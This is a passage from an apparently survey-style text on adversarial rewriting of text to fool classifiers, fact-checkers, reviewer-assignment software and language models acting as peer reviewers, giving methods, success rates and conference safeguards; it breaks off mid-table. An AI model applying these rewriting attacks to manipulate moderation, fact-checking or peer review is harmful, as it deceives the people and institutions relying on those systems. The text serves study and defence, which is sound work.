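Constrained beam search guarantees that the chosen words appear. Ordinary beam search tends to discard a partial text with a rare word before it generates the later words that would make the rare word fit. The constrained version groups partial texts by how many required words they contain and keeps the best few in each group, so a text with two required words competes only with others that have two. At the end, the program takes the most probable text that contains all the required words. With five texts per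 group and ten required words, it has to keep up to 55 partial texts instead of five. The method doesn't guarantee quality, and if the words have no natural place in the passage, the search may list them at the end.

### New sentences in a security paper

Eisenhofer and colleagues used a language model in this way in their attack on reviewer assignment. They fine-tuned OPT-350m, a small version of Meta's OPT with about 350 million parameters, on the security papers from which they had learned their synonyms. The model continues the text at the end of the related-work or discussion section, using suitable words from the requested set. These sections are a sensible choice because one more remark about other research or a limitation rarely disturbs the argument. Eisenhofer and colleagues do not specify whether they used a constrained search, a bonus for requested words or some other method.

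Their standard budget allowed an average of up to ten requested words per paper from the language model, so new sentences, like synonyms, supplied only a small share of the changes needed. The model could only add words, so lowering a word's count required another method.

New sentences also have more side effects than synonyms. Suppose the attacker wants "attestation", "firmware" and "enclave", and the model writes:

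"Remote attestation lets a server verify the firmware of an enclave before it releases encryption keys to a cloud application."

The assignment software removes words such as "the" and "before" and counts the remaining 12. Three of these were required, and the other nine are "remote", "lets", "server", "verify", "releases", "encryption", "keys", "cloud" and "application". At this rate, a text with ten required words would contain 30 other counted words.

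How much this matters depends on the effect of the other words. As a simplification, suppose each word changes a wanted reviewer's lead over an unwanted one by a fixed number of points. Each of the three required words adds 2 points, "cloud" adds 0.5, and "encryption" and "keys" each subtract 1.5 because the unwanted reviewer works on cryptography. The sentence then gains 3.5 points instead of the 6 from the required words alone. If "data" favours neither reviewer, replacing "encryption keys" with "data" raises the gain to 6.5. The attack therefore has to count the words again after each change and continue its search from the new total.

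Eisenhofer and colleagues acknowledge that the generated sentences are "not necessarily plausible". They included this step to test whether new text could contain the required words at all, and assumed that real attackers would polish it by hand. An attacker who fixes awkward wording may, however, remove a required word.

They also expected later models to write more plausible text. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. In that study, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reworded short political claims. The originals had an average perplexity of 207, and the successful rewrites averaged between 73 and 111, depending on the system under attack. The rewrites were also 28 to 54 percent longer, which may account for part of the difference, because later words in a text have more context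 to make them predictable. The result is only indirect evidence about required words, because GPT-4o was free to choose its own, and a text that has to include "enclave" and "firmware" could be harder to write smoothly.

### Comments under a news story

Neural classifiers don't just add up word counts, so an attacker may have no fixed list of words to include. *MALCOM* (Le, Wang and Lee, 2020) trained a language model to write text that would change the classifier's prediction. It targeted fake-news detectors that use both an article and the comments under it. Anyone with an account can post a comment, so the attacker doesn't need to control the article, and a comment doesn't change whether the article is true.

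Training the comment writer combined four aims with equal weight:

1. It should assign a high probability to real comments on the training articles.
2. A second network, trained to recognise generated comments, should mistake its output for real ones.
3. Its comments should resemble the articles' headlines in content.
4. A surrogate detector should give the article the label the attacker wants.

The fourth aim uses gradients from the surrogate and replaces each choice between whole words with a smooth approximation. The program then writes several comments for each article and posts the one closest to the article's subject.

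Le and colleagues tested the comments on celebrity stories and on rumours about breaking news. Against the detector used in training, the comments produced the wanted label 98 percent of the time on the first dataset and 97 percent on the second. Against five other detectors, the success rate averaged about 90 percent and ranged from 76 to 96. The attack was easier because all the detectors were trained on the same data, the articles had no other comments, and the detectors were only 61 to 78 percent accurate to begin with. In a baseline that apparently involved no attack, the detectors already gave the wanted label 42 to 65 percent of the time.

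Even a genuine comment copied from a related article with the label the attacker wanted fooled the five other detectors 64 to 82 percent of the time. Much of the attack's success therefore came from the detectors' reliance on comments, and the generator increased it further. When articles already had comments, the attack had to add more than one. In the white-box test on celebrity stories, it succeeded at least 80 percent of the time with two malicious comments for every five existing ones.

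One generated comment, under a story about why Hollywood no longer casts Renée Zellweger, reads "why do we need to ruin this season". It has little to do with the story, but many real comments are no better. A spelling filter removed about a third of the genuine ones. Crowd workers recognised machine-written comments in 61 percent of 46 answers, and picked them out of a pair in 54 percent of 120. Neither result differs significantly from guessing, though 46 answers are too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the two kinds apart. When the researchers dropped the second and third aims, the comments fooled the detectors slightly more often. However, the model tended to repeat a few words, and a filter for spelling and relevance removed most of these comments.

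### Rewriting one word at a time

An early method of rewriting whole sentences used BERT. Xu, Ramirez and Veeramachaneni (2020), in *Rewriting Meaningful Sentences via Conditional BERT Sampling*, start from the original sentence, hide a word at a random position, and draw a new word from the combined distribution

p_proposal(z) ∝ p_lm(z) × p_enforce(z)

Here p_lm is BERT's probability for word z, and p_enforce is higher for words that meet some further condition. Many such steps can change the sentence's structure, which a synonym attack can't do. For example, "Turkey is put on track for EU membership" became "EU puts Turkey on track for full membership", and the classifier's label changed from world news to business.

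The condition in their attack is that the sentence should stay close in meaning to the original:

p_enforce(z) = exp(−κ max(0, σ − s(z)))

where s(z) is the similarity of the new sentence to the original, σ is the minimum wanted and κ sets how strictly the method applies it. With σ at 0.95 and κ at 50, suppose one word has a BERT probability of 0.30 but lowers the similarity to 0.85, while another has 0.05 and keeps it at 0.96. The first gets a weight of 0.30 × e⁻⁵, or 0.002, and the second keeps its 0.05, so the method is about 25 times as likely to choose the second. Setting p_enforce to e^b for required words and 1 for all others would instead give the bonus for required words described earlier.

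Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for each category, using texts from all the other categories. An attack on a sports story, for example, uses a copy fine-tuned on world news, business and technology. This should make the wording of the new sentence less like that of a sports report, but it may also make the content less about sports.

The method measures how similar two sentences are by adding up the GloVe vectors of each sentence's words and comparing the totals. Addition ignores order, so "the Eagles beat the Browns" and "the Browns beat the Eagles" have the same total. In one altered story, an American football report that the Eagles had beaten the Browns 34 to 31 became an account of a team that "routs the Eagles" with a "21 - to - 22 victory" over the Browns. The altered story is still about sport, so the classifier's label of world news was wrong, but the story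 now gives a false account of the game. In another, a 15-month ban on live cattle exports became a 20-year ban on British beef.

The rewriting method had a higher success rate than TextFooler on all six datasets under the same limits on perplexity and similarity. The comparison favours the rewriting method because it steers towards the similarity measure used in the test, whereas TextFooler uses a different one.

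### Small changes taken from a large model's rewrites

Large language models can rephrase a passage in one step. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) used these models to attack classifiers of misleading content. They allowed at most 50 queries per text, which they considered closer to the limits on a real platform. Their system, TREPAT, needs the classifier's confidence score. They point out that platforms usually show users only a decision, so TREPAT cannot be used directly against them.

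TREPAT splits a text into sentences or phrases and has a language model with one to nine billion parameters reword each one. A full rewrite usually changes far more than is necessary, so TREPAT compares it with the original and separates the differences. In one example, "rise of" became "surge in", "is resulting in" became "has caused", and "discontent" became "unease". TREPAT can try these changes individually or together, using beam search with a width of five. It discards changes that only add or only delete words, because these often come from moving a phrase and make no sense by themselves. A simpler version of the system submits the rewrites whole.

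The table shows how often each method changed the label given by a BERT classifier, with automatic similarity scores for the successful texts.

| Texts | Average words | BERT-Attack | TREPAT, whole rewrites | TREPAT, separate changes | Similarity, whole rewrites | Similarity, separate changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda, short passages | 24 | 34.6% | 56.3% | 38.7% | 0.54 | 0.71 |
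| Claims with evidence | 41 | 30.9% | 64.4% | 44.4% | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Rumours on Twitter | 320 | 5.3% | 17.1% | 14.2% | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 | 0.0% | 30.0% | 18.5% | 0.90 | 0.94 |

BERT-Attack failed on every long news article because ranking the words used up its queries before it had replaced anything. A version that chose words at random instead reached 11 percent. Whole rewrites changed the most labels, while separate changes stayed closer to the original on every task. With 250 queries, an older word-by-word method that also uses beam search did better than TREPAT, so TREPAT's advantage depends on a small query limit. The results for claims also need caution because TREPAT rewords pieces of both the claim and the evidence in the classifier's input, and someone who posts a false claim can't usually edit the evidence against it.

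The size of the model that reworded the text made little difference. The kind of rewording mattered somewhat more. Making the style more informal worked best on news and encyclopedia text, while making it more formal worked best on tweets. A change of style may preserve the text's meaning while making it less like the classifier's training data. Larger victim classifiers, built on Google's Gemma models with two and seven billion parameters, were not consistently harder to fool than BERT.

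Two linguists compared 350 of TREPAT's altered texts with those the best competing attack produced from the same originals, without knowing which was which. When they had a preference, they judged TREPAT's text better at preserving meaning 64 to 75 percent of the time, depending on the task. They judged it more natural 52 to 59 percent of the time on three tasks but only 40 percent on claims with evidence. They agreed with each other on 75 percent of the comparisons of meaning and 63 percent of those of naturalness.

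These figures don't show how many texts kept their meaning, because the better of two altered texts can still have a different meaning from the original. The competitor was nearly always a form of BERT-Attack, and crowd workers in the study by Hauser and colleagues had rejected most of BERT-Attack's replacements. In one comparison, TREPAT turned "verified facts" into "confirmed data", while BERT-Attack replaced the newspaper name "Guardian" with "forward". TREPAT also made errors, such as "their sincerely-held belief beliefs", which can happen when it applies only part of a rewrite.

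### When the rewrite removes the offence

The attacks in *From Insight to Exploit* give a large language model more freedom. They target language models used as classifiers and need only the label the classifier outputs. In the fuller of the two attacks, one copy of a model explains why the text got its label, a second turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth rates its similarity to the original from 1 to 10. If the label stays the same or the rating is too low, the process repeats, up to eight times. The simpler attack leaves out the explanation and the tailored instructions.

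The fuller version had these success rates when the same model served as attacker and victim:

| Texts | GPT-4o | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 51.5% | 63.5% |
| Other spam | 47.4% | 61.3% |
| Fake news | 65.5% | 100.0% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 86.0% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 96.8% | 98.9% |

Offensive tweets gave the highest rate for GPT-4o and nearly the highest for Llama, but their correct label is also the easiest for a rewrite to change. In one tweet that rated a woman out of ten, the model replaced an insult with "this person" and kept the rating. The new tweet is still rude, but a reader could reasonably say it is no longer hateful or offensive. The study acknowledges that many of the rewritten tweets and comments were less aggressive than the originals. Some of the classifiers' supposed errors are therefore probably correct labels for milder texts.

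The same problem affects the transfer test, in which the researchers gave the successful texts to other classifiers. All the rewritten tweets from both models got past another hate-speech classifier. This could mean that the two classifiers share a weakness, or that the tweets were no longer hateful.

In the fake news tests, the model changed a claim that a congressman was responsible for a federal loan guarantee into a claim that he supported it. Knowing whether the first claim is true doesn't establish whether the second is. In the spam tests, the model often replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders. The study notes that a spammer could put the real details back, but this would change the classifier's input and could restore the original label.

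The rewrite of another spam message kept the phone number but replaced a vague "customer service announcement" with an invented story about changes to a monthly bill. A sentence encoder gave the pair a similarity of only 0.29, though the new message is still spam and serves the spammer's purpose at least as well. The study uses such cases to argue for judging similarity with a language model. The encoder gave 0.82 to two sentences that called the same project a complete success and a complete failure, while GPT-4o rated their similarity 1 out of 10. But language models sometimes misjudge similarity too. Llama gave high ratings to some rewrites that contained only fragments of the original message.

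### Rewriting a claim that software will check

Bethany and colleagues attacked systems that look up evidence before deciding whether a claim is true, so altering a claim can make either the search or the judgement fail. One copy of GPT-4o rewrites the claim, and a second revises the rewriting instructions after each failed attempt. The attacker sees only "true" or "false" and can make ten attempts. The tests used 500 political claims. The rates below compare the complete method with repeated rewriting under fixed instructions.

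| System | Accuracy before attack | Success, fixed instructions | Success, revised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.2% | 14.6% | 20.0% |
| ICL | 71.2% | 20.1% | 30.4% |
| Verifact | 82.4% | 35.9% | 40.3% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.0% | 95.0% | 97.0% |

The first three systems use large language models with web search. ClaimBuster is older and matches words. The study counted its "not enough info" replies as errors, so many of its failures were cases where it could no longer find a matching fact-check, not cases where it endorsed a false claim. TextFooler and three similar attacks succeeded at most 3.9 percent of the time against the three newer systems. These attacks need confidence scores, so they had to work through a surrogate. Their low success rates therefore reflect poorer access as well as the limits of changing single words or characters.

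Bethany and colleagues associate resistance with live web search, a close link between search and judgement, and higher accuracy before the attack. Four systems are too few to separate the effects of these factors, and higher accuracy did not always go with resistance, since Verifact was more accurate than ICL but easier to fool.

Each rewrite had to meet limits on two automatic similarity measures, pass a GPT-4o check that the main assertion was unchanged, and pass a check of its grammar and readability. The researchers set the similarity limits using human ratings of 200 pairs of claims, but no human judged the attack's output.

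The successful rewrites used more words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". The study treats this as a change of style, but these words can also change what a sentence claims. "The senator reportedly voted against the bill" can be true even when the senator voted for it, if someone reported a vote against it. A system that accepts the hedged sentence after rejecting the direct one may be classifying both correctly.

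## Manipulating the assignment of reviewers to papers

Large research conferences receive thousands of papers and use software to help decide who reviews each one. An author who can influence this choice may get a friendly reviewer, or one who doesn't know the subject well enough to see the paper's faults. The attack by Eisenhofer and colleagues changes a paper's wording to influence the choice, using both specialist synonyms and sentences from a language model. It targets a ranking of reviewers rather than a class label, so raising the wanted reviewer's score isn't enough, because the other reviewers' scores change at the same time.

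### How a topic model ranks reviewers

Eisenhofer and colleagues attacked Autobid, an open-source program that helped assign reviewers at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2017 and 2018. Its design closely follows that of the Toronto Paper Matching System, which many conferences use but whose code is not public.

Autobid counts the word stems in a submission and passes the counts to a topic model. The model, called latent Dirichlet allocation or LDA, learns topics from a collection of papers without anyone naming them. A topic is a list of probabilities for every word in the vocabulary, so a topic about hardware would give high probabilities to "processor" and "cache". LDA treats each document as a mixture of topics and estimates their shares from the document's words. Autobid does the same with each reviewer's earlier papers, then calculates

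score(r, x) = Σₜ θₜ(r) θₜ(x)

where θₜ(r) is the share of topic t in reviewer r's papers and θₜ(x) is its share in submission x.

Suppose there are only three topics (cryptography, malware and hardware) and each paper gets one reviewer. The author wants reviewer B instead of reviewer A, so they add words about hardware. The brackets give the shares of the three topics in that order.

| Reviewer | Score, original paper (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | Score, some hardware words (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | Score, many hardware words (0.1, 0.35, 0.55) |
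|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.345 |
| B (0, 0.7, 0.3) | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| C (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.445 |

A moderate change puts B first, but a larger change in the same direction puts C first. In a spam filter that adds up word weights, by contrast, extra good words can only help the message get through.

The attacker also has no gradient to follow, because LDA estimates each new document's topic shares by an approximate statistical procedure rather than a fixed formula that could be differentiated. Eisenhofer and colleagues therefore regard the usual gradient-based attacks as inapplicable to LDA. They cite a proof that manipulating the procedure is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. LDA also gives most words little weight, so an attacker has to change many of them.

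### Searching the counts, then editing the paper

The attack first ignores the document and searches for word counts that would produce the wanted ranking. To find useful words, it estimates how strongly each word w is associated with reviewer r:

Q_r(w) ∝ Σₜ P(w | t) P(t | r)

If "cache" has a probability of 0.02 in the hardware topic, 0.001 in the malware topic and zero in cryptography, its value is 0.0028 for reviewer A and 0.0123 for reviewer C. The attack keeps the 5,000 words with the highest values for each reviewer. To promote a reviewer, it adds words that are on that reviewer's list but not on the lists of nearby rivals, or removes words that are on all the rivals' lists but not on that reviewer's.

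The search is a form of beam search with some randomness. In the white-box tests it kept eight sets of word counts at a time and added or removed 128 words in each step. It judged a set by a loss, which for a wanted reviewer is

rank × (1 − score)

A wanted reviewer ranked eighth with a score of 0.40 adds 4.8 to the loss, and moving up to sixth with a score of 0.42 lowers this to 3.48. For an unwanted reviewer, the loss is the number of places they must fall to reach tenth, multiplied by the gap between their score and the tenth reviewer's. Once the ranking is right, the search looks for changes that widen the margin between the reviewers who get the paper and those who don't.

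The resulting counts may not correspond to any readable paper, so the attack alternates between counts and document:

1. It counts the stems in the current version of the paper.
2. It searches for changes to these counts that give the wanted ranking, using the scores from the assignment software.
3. It edits the paper to make as many of the requested changes as it can.
4. It extracts the text again and recounts. The new counts differ from the requested ones, because some edits were impossible and others had side effects.
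5. If the ranking is still wrong, it searches again from the new counts and avoids words that it could not edit.

When the attack adds a real paper to the bibliography to introduce one requested word, it also adds its authors' names and the rest of the title, which may also favour the wanted reviewer. Such side effects are hard to predict, so recounting the words after an edit matters a good deal. In tests that allowed hidden changes to the document file as well as visible ones, the attack succeeded 77.13 percent of the time when it edited the paper only once, and 100 percent of the time when it could alternate between editing and recounting often enough.

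### What the simulation found

Eisenhofer and colleagues simulated the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy with its real committee of 165 reviewers. They represented each reviewer with 20 published papers and used 32 accepted papers as submissions. Each submission went to the five highest-scoring reviewers, without the usual workload limits or conflict-of-interest checks. The attacker tried to bring in a reviewer ranked sixth to tenth, remove one of the top five, or do both. They chose these reviewers as targets because assigning a cryptographer to a paper on an unrelated subject would look suspicious.

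The three groups of results answer different questions:

| Attacker's access | Changes allowed | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Hidden changes, no limit | 99.7% | 704 to select a reviewer, 1,032 to remove one, 2,059 for both |
| White-box | Visible text only, base budget | 40.75% | Limited by the budget |
| White-box | Visible text only, four times the budget | 67.13% | Limited by the budget |
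| Black-box, eight surrogate models | Hidden changes, no limit | Up to 90% to select, 81% to remove | 7,556 (median) |

The first row shows how vulnerable the topic model is to an attacker who can set the word counts almost at will. The figures of 704 and 1,032, which the paper calls averages in one place and medians in another, equal about 9 and 13 percent of the words in an average submission. Individual attacks needed between 9 and 22,621 changes. A simpler search that ignored rival reviewers succeeded 92.2 percent of the time and needed more than twice as many changes. Replacing all five reviewers took a median of 5,968 changes and succeeded in 65 percent of cases.

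The visible-text results come closer to the question of whether rewording alone can mislead the software, but they cover only targets that needed at most 1,000 changes. Success across all targets would therefore almost certainly be lower than 40.75 percent. The base budget allowed:

- 25 replacements with synonyms
- an average of up to ten requested words in text from the language model
- 20 spelling mistakes
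- 25 real references, and five more with three extra words inserted in each

The synonyms could make at most 50 of the requested changes, the language model ten, the spelling mistakes 20 and the extra words in the references 15, or 95 in total. To reach 704 changes, the attack would need the other 609 to come from the 25 real references. That is about 24 useful words each, more than most references contain. The successful attacks with visible text were therefore probably mostly on the easier targets, or were helped by favourable side effects.

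None of the results isolates the effect of synonyms or generated text. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested all the visible edits together, then added two kinds of hidden change, so added references could account for much of the 40.75 percent success rate and the other edits for little. They describe added references as very effective, but give no separate success rate for them. The higher rate of 67.13 percent came with four times the budget, which makes the papers less plausible because it allows 80 spelling mistakes and 100 real references. The later test with human readers used only the base budget.

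In the black-box tests, the attacker had no access to the assignment system or its training data, but knew who was on the committee and could collect the members' papers to train surrogate models. A single surrogate is unreliable because LDA can produce quite different models from the same data, so the attacker looked for changes that worked on up to eight surrogates at once. This raised the median number of changes from 1,990 to 7,556, about as many words as an average submission contains. When Eisenhofer and colleagues tried 100 papers altered in this way on eight target systems, 96 percent succeeded against at least four of them, but only 34 percent succeeded against all eight.

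The attacker didn't need the conference's own training papers. Attacks succeeded 78.0 percent of the time when the surrogate models were trained on the same papers as the target, and 82.8 percent when they had no papers in common. All these black-box figures come from attacks that used hidden changes. An author couldn't visibly change almost every word and still have the same paper, so we can't infer from the 90 percent rate how well synonyms or generated sentences would work.

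### Whether readers noticed

To test whether reviewers would notice the edits, Eisenhofer and colleagues recruited 21 security researchers, of whom 15 were doctoral students and seven had never written a review. Each read one paper without knowing whether it had been altered, and 12 received an altered version. After the participants had written a short review and could no longer change it, the team asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how likely it was that the paper had been manipulated.

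Nobody gave a rating of 5. One of the 12 readers with an altered paper gave a 4, and so did two of the nine with an original. Recall was therefore 8 percent (one of 12 altered papers was flagged) and precision was 33 percent (one of three flagged papers was altered). The reader who correctly flagged an altered paper cited missing references and repetition, neither of which came from the attack. The same reader had noticed a spelling mistake and the generated text when judging the writing, but had not taken them as signs of manipulation.

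Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that altered papers are often indistinguishable from honest ones, but their sample is small. The standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 38 percent for recall, based on one detection in 12, and from about 1 to 91 percent for precision, based on three flags. The study does make it unlikely that readers of this kind would recognise most such papers, even when asked directly. It can't show that the edits go unnoticed, or that altered and original papers are equally convincing. It also can't show which edits are safe for an attacker, because the altered papers mixed all the visible kinds and could also contain changes to character encoding.

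### Neural matching and a colluding reviewer

Many machine-learning conferences now compare papers with a neural model instead of a topic model. Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah (2024), in *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, attacked one such model, SPECTER, which has been used by NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three of the largest of these conferences. SPECTER turns a paper's title and abstract into a vector of 768 numbers, and it is trained to give papers similar vectors if one cites the other. The matching software calculates the cosine similarity between the submission's vector and the vector of each of a reviewer's earlier papers, then takes the average or the maximum.

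In this scenario, an author and a reviewer work together. Conferences often let reviewers choose which of their papers the software should use, so the colluding reviewer can keep only the one closest to the submission. Suppose the reviewer has nine papers with a similarity of 0.60 to the submission and one with 0.90. The average is 0.63, but it rises to 0.90 if the reviewer removes the nine less similar papers.

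The author then edits the abstract in two stages. First, a language model, GPT-4, adds a theme from the reviewer's chosen paper as background. The attack then searches that paper for words the abstract must include. It appends each word to the abstract in turn, measures the new similarity, and keeps the word that raises the similarity most. It repeats this to select up to five words, which the author or GPT-4 works into the text. It then runs the search once more on the new abstract.

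In one example, an added sentence about robots searching for objects in unfamiliar buildings moved the colluding reviewer from 101st place to first for a paper about combining text and images. Another abstract used "manifold", "discrepancy" and "flow" from a mathematical paper, but in their everyday senses, as in a need that "has increased manifold". SPECTER's similarity score for the two papers still rose. An attacker can therefore add technical words without making technical claims.

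Hsieh and colleagues tested the attack with 3,218 papers and 7,900 reviewers from NeurIPS 2023. They mostly used reviewers who started in 101st place, because the conference platform OpenReview sets the similarity to zero for anyone below 100th. An attack succeeded if it moved the reviewer into the top five.

| Reviewer's papers | Abstract | Reached the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Only the closest one | Unchanged | 41% |
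| All, average similarity | Edited automatically | 32% |
| All, maximum similarity | Edited automatically | 49% |
| Only the closest one | Edited automatically | 93% |
| Only the closest one | Edited under human supervision | 92% |

The supervised result matters most for a practical attack because a person checked that every abstract was coherent and consistent with the paper. That attack succeeded in 23 of only 25 attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74 to 99 percent. The automatic attack succeeded in 93 percent of 300 attempts, but without that check. For reviewers who started in 1,001st place, the automatic attack reached the top five 67 percent of the time.

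Editing only the abstract, at 32 or 49 percent, is the closest match to an attack by an author without an accomplice, although the author in these tests still chose a reviewer who was meant to cooperate. Choosing papers, at 41 percent, does not change the submission, so no defence that examines the submitted text could catch it.

The figures of 92 percent for neural matching and 40.75 percent for a topic model come from attacks under different conditions, so they do not show that neural matching is more than twice as easy to fool. Hsieh and colleagues had a reviewer's help and the public weights of SPECTER, and they needed to influence only a title and an abstract. Eisenhofer and colleagues had to change the word counts of a whole paper within a fixed limit on visible edits. Hsieh and colleagues also left out workloads and conflicts of interest, so a high similarity does not guarantee the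 assignment.

An error is also harder to define in a ranking than in a classification. A reviewer ranked 101st out of 7,900 is in the top 1.3 percent and may be able to judge the paper well. The assignment is harmful because the reviewer has agreed to praise the paper, and no measure of similarity can detect that agreement.

The attacker does not need to know the current year's reviewers. Hsieh and colleagues compared the ranks that the attack produced among the 2022 and 2023 reviewers and found correlations between 0.62 and 0.93. An author can therefore test an abstract on last year's published list and stop editing once the colluding reviewer ranks first.

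They also tested the altered abstracts on 58 people who had or were working towards a doctorate and had reviewed for machine-learning conferences. The participants, who did not know the purpose of the experiment, spent about ten minutes on each paper. They wrote 67 short reviews of papers with altered abstracts and 49 of control papers. GPT-4 had paraphrased the control abstracts so that traces of machine writing would not distinguish the two groups.

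| Reviewers' answer | Altered abstracts | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract inconsistent with the paper | 24.2% | 6.3% |
| Abstract not coherent | 25.8% | 14.6% |

Only the difference in consistency was statistically significant. Written complaints about things the paper never mentioned appeared in 13.6 percent of reviews of altered papers and 4.1 percent of reviews of controls. Nobody suspected bad intent, though the form had no question about it, and an author could blame such faults on careless writing.

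The experiment may exaggerate how noticeable a real attack would be. Nobody had checked the altered abstracts, they contained slightly more inserted keywords than in the main tests, and the questions drew attention to the abstract. Still, readers did respond to the edits, an effect that the smaller study by Eisenhofer and colleagues had little chance of detecting. If readers in that study had complained about inconsistency at the rates seen here, there would have been about three complaints about its 12 altered papers and one or none about its nine originals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

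### When the reviewer is a language model

Some reviewers use language models to write their reviews, so authors can also try to influence the score that the model gives a paper. One detector classed 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, or 21 percent, as fully AI-generated.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Reviewer*, applied TextFooler and BERT-Attack to four language models acting as reviewers. Since a paper is too long to search word by word, they first had the model review it, then looked for wording that appeared in both the review and the paper. They attacked only those passages, and only the 50 most important words. The models gave each paper eight scores from 1 to 10 for qualities such as originality and clarity, and an attack succeeded if the total rose by at least one point. The results for 523 papers submitted to ICLR were:

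| Model acting as reviewer | TextFooler: success (average rise in total) | BERT-Attack: success (average rise in total) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89% (3.77) | 87% (3.59) |
| GPT-4o | 92% (4.71) | 89% (4.65) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85% (2.98) | 71% (2.36) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 91% (3.94) | 90% (4.17) |

The success rates reflect small changes in score. An attack counts as successful if it raises a total of up to 80 by one point, and the average rises are between 0.3 and 0.6 points per score. The models also ran with a setting that makes their answers vary slightly between attempts. Each attack queried the model about 50 times and looked for the highest total, so random variation would raise the result somewhat even if the edits did nothing. Lin and colleagues' statistical test confirms that scores rose, but it does not separate the effect of the edits from random variation.

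An attack that misspelled words instead of replacing them succeeded 81 to 91 percent of the time, so the choice of synonym seems to matter little. Some replacements were not synonyms. TextFooler changed "the model can also be used" to "the paragon can also be used", which any human reviewer would question. BERT-Attack changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery", which reads smoothly but reverses a technical claim. If the new claim is false, the change has made the paper worse, which is a second reason the higher score is wrong.

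An author can get a similar effect without searching for words. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a paper's source and an AI-written review of it, and asked for a rewrite. They tested 60 papers from ICLR 2026 with four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. Across the 24 combinations, review scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 1-to-10 scale. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents. The rise is close to the average rise per score in the study by Lin and colleagues, though the papers, models and scales differ. This method used a single rewrite instead of some 50 queries.

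Whether this counts as an attack depends on whether the rewritten papers deserved their higher scores. Reviewers are supposed to reward clear writing. Baumann and colleagues report that the rewrites added no experiments and mainly changed the style, with more cautious words such as "may" and "suggests" and more emphatic ones such as "strong" and "robust". They describe most of the more substantial additions as interpretations that the results did not support. The science therefore probably did not improve, but some of the rise in scores could still reflect easier reading. Measuring how much would take human experts who scored both versions without knowing which was which.

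The half-point rise is also small compared with other differences between AI reviewers. On the same 60 papers, GPT-based reviewers gave an average score of 7.3, Claude-based reviewers 6.1, and human reviewers 4.3. The rise would matter only if the conference gave the AI scores some weight, and then most for a paper near the acceptance threshold.

### Safeguards at conferences

Conferences can stop the hidden changes fairly easily. When Eisenhofer and colleagues had the assignment software read each page as an image, the way a person sees it, attacks that relied on hidden changes failed completely, but reading a paper took 56 seconds instead of 0.14. Attacks through the visible text worked as well as before, because this defense only ensures that the software reads the same words a person sees.

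Hsieh and colleagues recommend making such attacks less useful rather than trying to detect them. A conference can require reviewers to keep more of their papers in the system. This lowered the attacks' success rate in their tests, but it also stops honest reviewers from removing papers on subjects they no longer study. The conference can also use the average similarity instead of the maximum, or a compromise such as the 75th percentile. For the reviewer with nine papers at 0.60 and one at 0.90, the 75th percentile is 0.60, so a single close match no longer decides the outcome.

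Hsieh and colleagues also recommend adding randomness to the assignment. If no reviewer could have more than a 50 percent chance of getting a particular paper, even a perfect manipulation of the ranking would fail at least half the time. According to Hsieh and colleagues, randomness reduced the quality of matches very little in laboratory tests and at several real conferences. They told the operators of the affected conference platform about the attack before publishing it. The platform has since introduced safeguards based on their advice, and a major AI conference has used them. Hsieh and colleagues don't name the platform or the conference, and they give no figures for how well the safeguards work in practice.

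Conferences have mostly relied on rules about who may use language models to write reviews, and Baumann and colleagues found no consensus among them. ICLR allowed reviewers to write with language models in 2026, while NeurIPS had banned them from the core tasks of reviewing in 2025. In 2026, ICML let authors choose between reviewers who could use a model to understand the paper and polish the review, and reviewers who could not use one at all. To enforce the stricter option, it put watermarks in the PDFs that could reveal when someone had given a paper to a model. It found violations in about 1 percent of all reviews and rejected 497 papers as a result, about 2 percent of submissions.

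ICML also rejects papers that contain hidden instructions to AI reviewers. None of these rules covers synonyms or rewriting, because authors are allowed to use language models to improve their prose. Baumann and colleagues point out that an author could "launder" a paper, as they call it, and disclose doing so without breaking any conference's current policy.

They want conferences to test whether AI reviewers resist this kind of rewriting before letting those reviewers influence decisions. Two conferences are running more general trials in 2026. NeurIPS randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work without a language model, with free use of one, or with structured help from one. Senior committee members then judge the reviews without knowing which group each came from. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, shows AI reviews only to the authors, after they have replied to the human reviewers.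 The AI reviews play no part in the decision, so an author gains nothing by raising the scores they give.

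## When altered text is plausible to a reader

A reviewer who reads an altered paper normally sees only the altered version. They may notice a strange word, but they can't tell that a sentence used to mean something else. Plausibility therefore involves two comparisons, one with the original text and one with ordinary texts of the same kind. It has four parts:

- Preserved meaning: the altered text makes the same claims as the original.
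- Grammar: the alteration adds no errors.
- Naturalness for the genre: the wording suits a text of this kind.
- Absence of suspicion: the reader doesn't think that someone, or some program, has tampered with the text.

Morris and colleagues consider genre when judging whether a reader would suspect that a text was altered. In their example, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" becomes "Am I gonna compare thee", and a reader may suspect a change because Shakespeare never used "gonna". But a reader could also take the line for a parody, so it helps to assess genre and suspicion separately.

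A text can pass any three of these tests and fail the fourth. Suppose a clinical note contains the sentence "The patient started warfarin in March after a clot in her leg." These invented versions each have one fault:

| Altered version | Meaning | Grammar | Genre | No suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
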